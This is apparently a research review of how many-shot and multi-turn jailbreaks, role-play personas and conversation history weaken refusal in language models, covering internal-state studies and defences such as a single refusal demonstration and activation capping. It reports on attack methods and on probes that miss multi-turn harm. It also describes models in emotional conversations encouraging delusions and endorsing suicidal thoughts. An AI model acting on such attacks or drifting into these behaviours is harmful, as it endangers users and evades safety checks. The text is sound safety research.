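Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, looked for the effect in the hidden states of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They first took harmful and harmless prompts with no examples and used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the hidden states varied most. The harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups when plotted along these directions. The researchers then placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and plotted the hidden state at the final token.

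With one example, the states lay among those of harmful prompts, and the model refused. With 16, they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. In both models, the states for 2, 4 and 8 examples fell between these two groups, in that order.

The drift could mean that the model no longer recognises the request as harmful, or only that its tendency to refuse has weakened. Zhao and colleagues found that the last token of a request mainly tracks harm, while the last formatting token tracks refusal. Chen and colleagues specify only "final-token hidden states", so it is unclear which of the two they measured. Their map also comes from short prompts, and they do not plot the same request after 16 harmless examples, so some of the drift may come from the longer prompt or the question-and-answer format.

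Reaching the harmless side also doesn't guarantee compliance. With 32 examples, twice as many as in the plot, Qwen2.5 fulfilled only 22.0% of harmful requests in one test and 39.5% in another, which according to the paper used the same number of examples.

### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues explain the drift by comparing examples in a prompt to training data. The comparison is exact for linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax.

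Start with a layer that multiplies an input k by a weight matrix W to produce y = Wk. If L is the error on a training example and η is the step size, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

ΔW = −η (∂L/∂y) kᵀ

Writing v for −η ∂L/∂y, the correction to the output, gives ΔW = vkᵀ. After one step on a batch of examples, the layer responds to a new input q with

(W + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q = Wq + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q)

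The last sum is also the formula for linear attention. Each earlier token has a key k, which determines how well it matches the current token's vector q, and a value v, which holds the content it passes on. The head multiplies each value by its match, kᵢ · q, and adds the results. Including the examples in the prompt therefore has the same effect on the output as adding Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ to the weights, but the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

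For instance, suppose W leaves its input unchanged and q is (1, 0). An example with key (1, 0) and value (0, 2) has a match of 1, so it moves the output from (1, 0) to (1, 2). An example with key (0, 1) has a match of 0 and changes nothing. If keys represent the kind of request and values represent the kind of answer, examples of harmful questions will mostly affect how the model responds to harmful questions.

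This identity does not hold in real attention, because the softmax makes each added example reduce the weight on the rest. The weights are also no longer linear in q, so no single change to W reproduces the attention output for every possible request.

The values v are also a difficulty, because in training they come from the error on an example's answer, while in attention they come from weights the model has already learned. Nothing requires them to equal the correction that training would make. The identity holds for any text in the prompt, including nonsense, so it shows that a prompt can act like a change to the weights, but not that harmful examples act like training on harmful answers.

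Chen and colleagues use a more general identity that also covers real attention. If A is the attention output without an example and ΔA is the change that the example causes, then for the MLP weights W that follow,

W(A + ΔA) = (W + (WΔA)Aᵀ / ‖A‖²)A

The weight update is exactly equivalent to adding the examples because AᵀA equals ‖A‖². But any change to the input has such an equivalent update, and the update depends on A and hence on the request. The researchers connect this result to harmful fine-tuning by defining the hidden state after the examples as the state after a gradient step on them, which assumes the equivalence they want to prove. They then estimate the resulting shift.

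Chen and colleagues' formula for the shift also averages over the examples. If every example pushes the state in a similar direction, the formula predicts about the same shift for one example as for 16, unless the step size grows with the number of examples, but the measured drift kept growing as examples were added. They acknowledge that the theory is an approximation that omits details of architecture and safety training. A direct test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples and check whether its hidden states move in the same direction as they do when the examples are in the prompt.

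### One example of refusal

The fine-tuning account led Chen and colleagues to a defence called SafeEnd. If the account is right, an example of refusal should counteract the harmful examples. SafeEnd therefore adds one fixed exchange to every prompt, in which an assistant briefly refuses a harmful request. It needs no training and no access to the model's internals.

SafeEnd reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack, tested on two sets of harmful requests, from 76.7% to 2.8% in Llama-3.1 and from 45.2% to 1.9% in Qwen2.5. With two methods that retrain the model, the rates for Llama-3.1 were 33.3% and 30.3%. SafeEnd also worked on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although many-example prompts succeeded against these models only about 10% of the time even without it.

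The result depends on where the refusal goes. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1 with 32 harmful examples.

| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Among them | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the final request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

This pattern does not fit the explanation that motivated the defence. Chen and colleagues describe the total shift in the request's hidden state as the sum of a harmful shift and a safe one. A sum does not depend on order, so the refusal should have worked about equally well in any position. It actually works best after the request, where it cannot change the request's hidden states.

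SafeEnd may instead work like a prefilled refusal, since the last text before the model's answer is a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that even base models usually keep refusing once an answer has opened that way. But the model must still use information about whether the request is harmful, rather than simply repeating the refusal, at least when no harmful examples come before the request. With SafeEnd, Llama-3.1's refusal rate on harmless questions that sound alarming rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%, and its score on school mathematics fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%.

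The success rates come from a classifier that looks for harmful answers, so an irrelevant reply would count as a success for the defence. Chen and colleagues also did not test the defence against attackers who adapt to it, which they leave for future work.

### Examples as evidence about expected behaviour

A rival account treats examples as evidence from which the model infers how it should behave. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, suppose that a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode of answering. Safety training makes the harmful mode unlikely but does not remove it. By Bayes' rule, each example d then changes the odds between the modes:

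log odds(harmful : safe) = log prior odds + Σ log [ P(dᵢ | harmful mode) / P(dᵢ | safe mode) ]

Each conditional probability also depends on the earlier examples. An example that is twice as likely under the harmful mode doubles that mode's odds. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and each example doubles them, the harmful mode becomes more likely than not after ten examples, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

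| Examples | Odds of the harmful mode | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 1,000 | 97.0% |

With these figures, a model that gives a harmful answer 80% of the time in the harmful mode and 1% of the time in the safe mode would give one about 41% of the time after ten examples.

This account explains why a few examples may have no effect and why training only delays the effect. If training lowers the prior odds to 1 in a million, the model needs 20 examples instead of 10 to reach even odds. The account also helps to explain why Anil and colleagues found that examples of one kind of harm did not carry over to another, whereas a varied set did. Examples from a single category are evidence that the assistant answers that sort of question, but it takes varied examples to suggest that it answers anything.

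But the worked example does not reproduce the power law. If each example doubles the odds, the probability rises from 3% to 97% between the fifth and fifteenth examples, whereas Anil and colleagues saw gradual improvement over hundreds of examples. To match the power law, later examples would have to raise the odds by less. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by subtracting a term for redundancy between similar examples, but the theory is harder to disprove because that term can take many values.

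They also looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text. They collected hidden states from its responses after different sets of examples, then fitted one, two, three and four clusters to those states. Two clusters gave the best balance between accuracy and simplicity, scoring 96,813 on a measure where lower is better. The others scored between 100,323 and 104,936. But refusals and helpful answers contain different words, so their hidden states could form two clusters even if the model had inferred nothing about modes.

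The request's hidden state drifts steadily, which fits both accounts because evidence adds up in the log odds much as weight updates do. Prompts that mix different kinds of examples are a better way to tell the two accounts apart.

### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed examples of an assistant answering harmful questions with examples of it answering harmless ones. If models learn only that the assistant always complies, both kinds should have the same effect. Dai and Patel tested four models on 1,404 harmful requests. They counted an answer as compliance unless a classifier labeled it a refusal.

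When the total number of examples was fixed, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B generally complied more as the share of harmful examples rose. GPT-OSS-20B complied with 10.3% of requests when given no examples, and its compliance stayed low even with 128.

Dai and Patel then fixed the number of harmful examples, H, varied the number of harmless ones, B, and fitted

log odds(comply) = β₀ + β₁ log(H + 1) + β₂ log(B + 1)

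A negative β₂ means harmless examples reduce compliance with harmful requests. The last column of the table shows the effect each coefficient implies for adding 31 harmless examples to a prompt that had none, using natural logarithms.

| Model | β₂ | Odds of compliance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
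| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 |

Under the simplest evidence account, a harmless example should not change the odds, because a model would answer a harmless question in either mode. This matches the OLMo result. Linear attention leads to a similar prediction if the keys of harmless questions match a harmful request poorly. With a softmax, harmless examples also draw attention away from harmful ones, which could explain the reductions in Gemma and Llama.

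Competition for attention can't fully explain Llama's results, though. When only 16 of 64 examples were harmful, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples. Weakening the effect of the harmful examples could at most have returned compliance to the rate with no examples, so the harmless examples must have made refusal more likely in some other way. They may have reinforced the role of a helpful and harmless assistant, as Dai and Patel suggest. This fits the evidence account if ordinary conversations are more typical of the safe mode.

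The effect of harmless examples also depends on training. OLMo's developers released versions of the model from successive training stages. In the version trained only to imitate example answers, β₂ was +0.092, so harmless examples made harmful compliance more likely. This effect disappeared after the next stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. The earlier version seems not to have separated general helpfulness from willingness to help with harmful requests. The evidence comes from one model family, because few developers publish intermediate versions.

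Order mattered in every model except GPT-OSS. With 32 examples of each kind, putting the harmful ones just before the request rather than at the start raised compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Neither simple sum accounts for order. Real fine-tuning depends on order because later steps can overwrite earlier ones, and a model inferring behaviour from a conversation might reasonably give more weight to recent turns. SafeEnd's refusal may work best at the end for a similar reason.

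Two modes also don't fully describe what some models learn. When all the examples began their answers with the same neutral label, Llama copied the label in 86.9% of its refusals, so it had learned the examples' format without learning to comply. Gemma almost never copied an opening when it refused, even though 52.1% of its compliant answers copied an opening that expressed agreement. In Gemma, refusal seems to override whatever else the examples teach. Dai and Patel measured only behaviour, so the internal cause of this difference is unknown.

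### Harmless and meaningless filler

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached a different conclusion about harmless examples. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, ordinary prose or meaningless placeholder text, and measured how often Llama-3.1, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 models fulfilled 50 clearly harmful requests.

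In the Llama models, harmless exchanges raised the attack success rate at least as much as harmful ones, and often more. Meaningless text also raised it, and in Llama-3.1 it did so more than harmful examples. Prompt length affected the success rate more than the number of examples did. As prompts grew longer, the rate typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and then rose again near the maximum length.

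Neither account of learning from examples explains these results, because placeholder text contains no harmful answers to train on and no evidence that an assistant should comply. Some of the effect must come from length itself, possibly because a longer prompt dilutes the model's attention to the request.

Most of the prompts opened with an instruction intended to weaken refusal, which is an important confound. With a safe instruction instead, the models largely resisted until the prompt neared its maximum length. In prompts padded with filler, that weakening instruction may therefore have caused most of the compliance, while harmful examples may have made the prompt easier to recognise as an attack. Llama-3.1's developers had trained it to resist many-example prompts, which would make it more likely to recognise one.

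A comparison with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B supports this explanation. As expected, harmful examples raised the success rate on the base model, while harmless ones had little effect. The instruction-tuned version was less vulnerable to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones, and Kim and colleagues conclude that current safety training may reduce one weakness while increasing another.

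Dai and Patel found that harmless examples made the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B refuse more, which seems to contradict this. The most obvious difference between the studies is that Dai and Patel's prompts had no instruction to weaken refusal. Testing harmful examples, harmless examples and placeholder text at the same lengths, with and without the instruction, would show whether the instruction explains the disagreement.

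### Narrow examples and broad misbehaviour

Examples of bad behaviour can also affect answers to unrelated, harmless questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and first saw it in models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer. A prompt alone can also cause it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave models eight examples of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then asked 64 questions on varied topics. They presented the same advice both as answers an assistant had given and as documents to consult.

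Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as an assistant's answers than when it appeared in documents, where the rate stayed below 1%. The gap also appeared on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime, where the financial examples produced misaligned answers 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the documents. Blinded human reviewers confirmed the main difference.

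Further tests traced the gap to whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. A question-and-answer layout had no effect when labels identified the answers as bad examples or other people's cases. Adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate of misaligned responses with financial documents from zero to 68.0%. The same instruction had no such effect when the documents contained safe advice of the same length.

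This supports the view that models treat examples as evidence about their own expected behaviour. Reckless advice is much stronger evidence of how the assistant should act when it appears in an assistant's answer than when it appears in a document. The fine-tuning account could also fit the gap, but only if it explains why the same words produce a different update in a document. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following would explain the results of their added instruction equally well.

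Susceptibility varied widely among recent models. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap than Gemini, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weak one only with examples of false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Adding examples did not always widen the gap. In Gemini, the gap for financial advice was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts as refusals increased. Neither account in its simple form predicts this pattern.

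The source of the text mattered in some models. With the instruction to continue, Gemini was about equally affected whether the advice appeared as its own earlier answers or as the output of a software tool. Grok gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time after earlier assistant answers about finance, but less than 2% after tool output. In another test, a system message marking the examples as untrusted evidence reduced Gemini's rate of misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero in all four conditions. Liu and colleagues did not try attacks optimised to defeat that message.

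There is little evidence from inside the models about how this happens. Liu and colleagues analysed the models' internal representations, but their causal steering test gave a negative result. They therefore claim to have found the conditions under which the behaviour appears, but not its internal mechanism.

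## How conversation history and persona change refusal

Multi-turn attacks use real conversation history instead of invented examples, and move from harmless questions to a harmful goal in small steps. Two studies of these attacks seem to conflict. In one, the model's hidden states looked more harmless as the conversation grew, but in the other, harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from harmless ones.

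### The same answer looks more harmless after a longer conversation

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied Crescendo, an attack in which each question builds on the model's previous answers. They tested Llama-3 8B and a version hardened with circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to move its hidden states for harmful text away from their original direction. In 20 automated attempts at each of ten harmful goals, the attack succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the hardened one. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of only 3.8% for unfamiliar single-prompt attacks.

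The researchers then examined five successful conversations in depth. They carried these out by hand because the automatic judge's verdicts did not always match their definition of success. For each conversation, they gave the model the final harmful answer preceded by the last k exchanges. With k = 1, the input contained only the last question and the answer, and larger values included more of the history. The answer's tokens were the same each time, so any change in their hidden states came from the text before them.

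For comparison, Bullwinkel and colleagues used 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges to train and test a probe, which predicted from the hidden state at one answer token whether the exchange was harmful. The probe was 99.7% accurate on the original model and 99.9% on the hardened one. These figures may be too high, because the researchers describe splitting the data by token, which would put tokens from the same answer in both the training and test sets.

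As k increased, the probes labelled fewer tokens of the final answer as harmful. The share dropped sharply between k = 1 and k = 2 in four of the five conversations. With the full history, the answers in both models lay closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single question contains enough explicit harm to move the model out of the harmless region, so it keeps answering. Circuit breakers were trained on single exchanges and may therefore fail to trigger.

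The probes gave nearly identical results when the researchers put the whole history into one user message, so it made almost no difference whether the model appeared to have written the earlier answers. Masking the model's earlier answers raised the share of harmful tokens in some conversations but changed it little in others. Replacing the history with a direct harmful request raised the share substantially every time.

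This last result also points to a weakness in the probes. Their harmful training examples followed openly harmful requests, so the probes may detect those requests as well as harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may measure some difference other than harmfulness. They also did not place the final answers after harmless conversations of the same length, so some of the shift may come from the extra turns alone.

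### Harmful conversations become easier to distinguish

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) worked on a much larger scale, testing Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with Crescendo and two other automated attacks, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. Their training goals came from JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful goals with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. They made 20 attempts at each goal, with up to ten turns per attempt, for a total of 2,000 attacks on the harmful goals for each combination of model and method. For testing, they chose 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another dataset, all different in meaning from the training goals.

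At each turn, they gave the model one of four versions of the conversation:

| Condition | What the model read |
|---|---|
| Full history | Everything up to the current user message |
| No history | The current user message alone |
| Neutral history | The original goal, stated directly after harmless filler turns |
| Compressed history | The whole conversation as a single user message |

The neutral condition separates the effect of a long conversation from the effect of its content, which Bullwinkel and colleagues could not do.

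Husieva and Alvarez read hidden states at the last token of the user's message and at the end-of-turn token that follows it, in eight layers. They computed these directions, among others:

v_single = mean(harmful goals) − mean(harmless goals), with each goal stated alone

v_multi = mean(final turns of attacks) − mean(final turns of harmless dialogues)

v_outcome = mean(successful attacks) − mean(failed attacks)

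The harm directions v_single and v_multi use the last token of the user's message, and v_outcome uses the end-of-turn token. Another harm direction uses the goals after neutral filler.

The researchers then measured how well each direction ranked harmful conversations above harmless ones. The AUC rose from early to late turns, particularly for the v_multi direction and for the Crescendo and ActorAttack attacks. It was highest with the full history, and removing or compressing the history generally lowered it, so the harm signal depended on more than the current message. The directions separated harmful from harmless conversations best in the middle and later layers.

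Husieva and Alvarez point out that later messages in an attack may state the harmful aim more openly, which would make them easier to distinguish and explain part of the rise. The direction could also be detecting an attack's style. Directions from different attack methods had low to moderate cosine similarity, and each generally worked best on the method that produced it. X-Teaming directions transferred especially poorly.

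### How both findings can hold

A harm signal can weaken over a long conversation and still separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. Suppose the signal averages 0 for single harmless requests and 10 for single harmful ones, and a detector flags anything above 5. Suppose also that by the end of long conversations, the harmless ones score between 0 and 1 and the harmful ones between 2 and 3. Every harmful conversation still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1, but the detector flags none of the harmful conversations.

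Bullwinkel and colleagues' probes work like this detector, because they classify tokens by a boundary learned from single exchanges. Husieva and Alvarez instead measured a ranking, comparing attacks with harmless dialogues that were also several turns long. Their best direction also came from multi-turn conversations, so it could detect a form of harm that a probe trained on single exchanges would miss.

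The studies also measured the model's state at different tokens. Husieva and Alvarez measured it at the end of the user's message, before any answer existed, while Bullwinkel and colleagues measured it within the answer. A model could represent the conversation as harmful at the first position and the answer as relatively harmless at the second. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports that, even within a single prompt, intervening at an earlier token, such as the question mark that ends a request, triggered refusal more readily than intervening at the last token.

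Both results imply that detectors trained on single requests can fail in conversations. Husieva and Alvarez go further and conclude that multi-turn attacks do not work by suppressing the model's representation of harm. Their AUC cannot establish this, because it would stay high if the signal weakened in every conversation without changing how the conversations rank. They also did not change any hidden states, so they could not test whether the harm signal influenced the answers.

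### Successful attacks are a poor proxy for refusal

Husieva and Alvarez also report that harm directions were only weakly aligned with v_outcome, a direction they call refusal-related. This direction is a proxy for refusal. A classifier scored the final answer of each attack, and the researchers counted a score of at least 0.5 as success. A failed attack might have ended in a refusal or in an answer that was vague or useless to the attacker.

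v_outcome would also align weakly with harm even if harm strongly influenced refusal. Successful and failed attacks both pursue harmful goals, so subtracting one average from the other removes much of what they share. Ordinary refusal directions retain the difference in harm. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports much closer alignment between its harm and refusal directions, with cosines of 0.76 to 0.97 of the attainable maximum across models and 0.78 for Llama-3.1 8B. Those refusal directions are uncertain, however, because the models rarely complied in ordinary conversation.

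Because v_outcome compares the final turns of successful and failed attacks, it could also partly measure how long each conversation lasted. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) analysed 7,525 Crescendo attacks with a limit of eight turns. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones used all eight. Classifiers using only the conversation's text predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.991, mostly by detecting how long the conversation was. When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the first six turns of conversations with at least six, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

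### The Assistant Axis

A long conversation could also weaken refusal by changing the model's persona, the character it is playing. Models learn from ordinary text to write as many different characters, and later training makes a helpful assistant the default. If refusing harmful requests is part of the assistant persona, a model that departs from that persona may refuse less.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this persona in the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked the model 240 questions in each role. With five prompts per role, this produced 1,200 answers. A separate model judged how fully each answer adopted the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the hidden states over the tokens of its answers, and then computed

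v = mean(default assistant answers) − mean(fully played roles)

The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis. A high projection onto it means the model's state resembles its ordinary answers, and a low one means it resembles role-play. The axis is close to the direction along which the roles varied most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. The difference between the assistant and other characters is therefore a major part of how these models represent personas.

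Attacks that assigned models a harmful persona succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same harmful questions without a persona. Steering the models towards the assistant end of the axis made harmful answers much less common. The steered models mostly engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer rather than refusing, and refusals rose slightly in only some models.

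Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recomputed the axis in Qwen3-32B with 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original. In a persona attack across nine languages, steering towards the assistant reduced the share of clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. These steering results support the causal result, but they come from a single attack prompt and a model that Lu and colleagues had already used.

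### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues tested whether the persona changes without an attack by having other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas for every pairing of simulated user and tested model. The projection stayed in the assistant range during help with coding and writing. It fell much further in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI, in all three models and with all three simulated users.

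The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the projection moved from the previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and less on the previous position. However, the latest message is itself a product of the conversation. Their analysis also did not include the previous position as a predictor, so it cannot show how much additional influence the history has.

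In one example, continuing the conversation restored refusal. Qwen first played a criminal character and answered harmful questions in that role. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, the projection returned to the assistant range, and Qwen refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs. The history still contained the original role and all the harmful answers.

A model's persona may be less stable in coding conversations than 15 turns suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations on long records of coding sessions and found substantial persona drift in some of them. The drift mainly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves. Most of the models were reading sessions written by another model, so the result may partly reflect imitation of that model. The study measured behaviour, not hidden states, and a change of tone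 need not make a model more willing to cause harm.

Lu and colleagues tested the link to harm directly. They combined the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions to create 2,750 opening turns, and followed each with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The further an opening turn had moved the model from the assistant end, the more harmful answers tended to follow. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The role itself also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Openings that left the model near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

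### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to prevent drift, which they call activation capping. It sets a minimum τ for the projection onto the axis:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v has length one. If τ is 5 and a state has a projection of 3, then min(3 − 5, 0) is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. A state with a projection of 7 doesn't change, because min(7 − 5, 0) is zero. Ordinary steering would move both states by the same amount.

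The researchers applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in the answers they had used to map the personas. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 persona attacks. It did not reduce overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

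They chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the trade-off may be less favourable on new ones. About 40% of the original harmful answers remained. The cap limits only a persona's distance from the assistant, so a harmful character that stays close to the assistant could pass unchanged.

The English threshold does not carry over to other languages. Yoo and colleagues computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages, and its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 in Spanish to 0.378 in Swahili. In all 30 languages other than English, the model's ordinary state lay below the English threshold. The cap would therefore alter normal answers in those languages, especially where training text is scarce.

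### Does refusal depend on persona?

Lu and colleagues measured harmful answers, which can become less common without any increase in refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) examined refusal in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Zhong and Li computed a "compliant persona" direction from prompts with opposite instructions and added it at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests. They then tried to restore refusal by either adding a refusal direction or removing the persona direction.

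| Change to the model | Refusal in Llama | Refusal in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona direction added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona direction added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona direction added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
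| Persona direction added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona direction added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that earlier layers still compute a refusal, but that the persona controls whether later layers express it. The random control shows that not just any removal restores refusal. On 50 harmless prompts, the models remained coherent and never refused under the conditions tested, so the persona direction had not simply broken them.

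However, the experiment's design explains much of this pattern. A vector added at layer 20 cannot change earlier layers while the model reads the prompt, so any suppression had to happen late. Removing the direction at layer 20 removes it where it was added, so refusal should return almost automatically. The result at layer 22 is more informative because two layers had already processed the added vector, but it still shows only that removing an artificial change largely reverses its effect. Restoring refusal by removing the direction in a model that had taken on a persona during a conversation would be stronger evidence.

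The name "persona" may also be wrong. One set of instructions told the model to answer every question fully, and the other told it to withhold information and refuse. The difference between them may represent an instruction to comply rather than a change of character. The direction was not simply refusal reversed, since its cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But its cosine with the Assistant Axis was just 0.10 and 0.13, so the experiment gives little evidence about what happens when a model drifts along that axis.

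Less refusal also did not always mean harmful compliance. In the steered Llama, 42.2% of answers counted as harmful, and 56.2% were neither recognised refusals nor harmful answers. Zhong and Li describe the second group as typically incoherent or off-topic. It may also include refusals in unfamiliar wording, because 25.9% of answers from the unmodified Qwen fell into it. The comparison between early and late refusal directions is also uncertain, because after the early addition in Llama, one classifier labelled 98.1% of answers unsafe, while another judge found almost no harmful information in them.

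*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) comes closer to a natural test because it used role-play prompts to create the persona. In Falcon-Mamba, a language model without attention, removing the persona direction alone left the attack success rate at 79.5%. Strengthening refusal alone brought it to 38.0%, and doing both brought it to 17.5%. The persona therefore weakened the effect of the refusal signal, but removing it alone did not make the model refuse. In Mistral 7B, which has attention, both changes together reduced the rate only from 86.0% to 51.0%. The persona and refusal directions were opposed in the models without attention and similar in those with it, so their relationship probably differs between architectures.

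Another experiment suggests that the active persona changes the effect of a given intervention. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that when the same direction was added at the same strength, harmful compliance rose from zero to 95% under an evil persona but reached only 45% under the assistant. The assistant became more compliant even though a judge still gave its answers about the lowest possible score for evilness, so the change in persona, which the paper gives as the cause, cannot fully explain the loss of refusal.

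### Does persona drift explain the effect of conversation history?

Neither multi-turn study measured the Assistant Axis, so the link between persona drift and their results is indirect, and it probably varies with the kind of conversation. A gradual attack made up of factual questions resembles the technical explanations and practical requests that kept models near the assistant end of the axis. The model could therefore remain a helpful assistant and comply because each step looks like an ordinary request. This explanation would fit Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that the final answer looked relatively harmless, and it would not require persona drift.

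The compressed conversations also favour this explanation over a gradual change in the model's own character. When Bullwinkel and colleagues presented the whole history as one user message, its content was generally enough for the attack to work, even though the model had not acted out a changing persona over several turns. The model could still have inferred such a persona from the text, as it may do with example exchanges.

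Persona drift has better support as a cause in emotional conversations. Lu and colleagues replayed several of these with the same user messages and activation capping switched on. In the originals, the models came to encourage users' delusions or isolation, and in one case endorsed suicidal thoughts. With the cap, Qwen responded more cautiously to the delusions, and both models suggested that isolated users seek contact with other people. Because the user messages were identical, the cap must have caused the difference. But it also changed the model's earlier answers, which became part of the history for later turns. The replays therefore cannot separate the effect of a steadier persona from that of a safer conversation history.

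## Whether the model still recognises harm while producing it

Kwon found that a prefill can stop a model from refusing while its hidden states still mark the request as harmful. Whether the model then "recognises" the harm depends on the meaning of the word, which researchers use in three senses. Each sense needs different evidence.

Harm is readable if a probe can distinguish harmful text from harmless text using only the model's hidden states. A convincing test needs harmful and harmless texts that match in topic, wording and source, because otherwise the probe may separate them by those differences instead of by harm. The probe should also work on text unlike its training data.

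Harm is reportable if the model identifies the text as harmful when asked. Researchers have to ask about harmless text too, or a model that calls everything harmful would get a perfect score. The question also becomes part of the context, so the answer may reflect a judgement the model made only after being asked.

Harm is used if the signal affects what the model writes, which only a controlled intervention can show.

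A signal can pass one of these tests and fail another, for example by being readable in a model's hidden states but not reflected in its output. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) examined guard models, which judge whether an AI agent has acted safely. It compared pairs of records with identical messages and the same final action, differing only in that one left out some information about the tool the agent used. The guards' verdicts did not reflect this difference, but a ranking based on their hidden states placed the unsafe record higher with an accuracy of up to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. In general-purpose models, the accuracy reached 0.98. However, the hidden states may have encoded only that information was missing, and not that this was dangerous.

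A model can also report that a request is harmful without refusing it. The harm direction that Zhao and colleagues found could change a model's answer about whether a request was harmful, but adding it often did not make Qwen2 or Llama-2 refuse.

### Danger signals before the answer begins

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, measured how strongly a model registers danger just before it answers. They applied the Jacobian lens at the last token before the answer and took the 100 highest-ranked tokens in each layer. They then counted how many of these were on a fixed list of 170 words about refusal, risk and illegality, and added up the counts over all layers to get a total T for each prompt. Their main measure compares 313 harmful requests with 320 harmless prompts that contain alarming words:

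SafetyAUC = P( T(harmful) > T(harmless) )

| Model | SafetyAUC | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7% | 75.4% |
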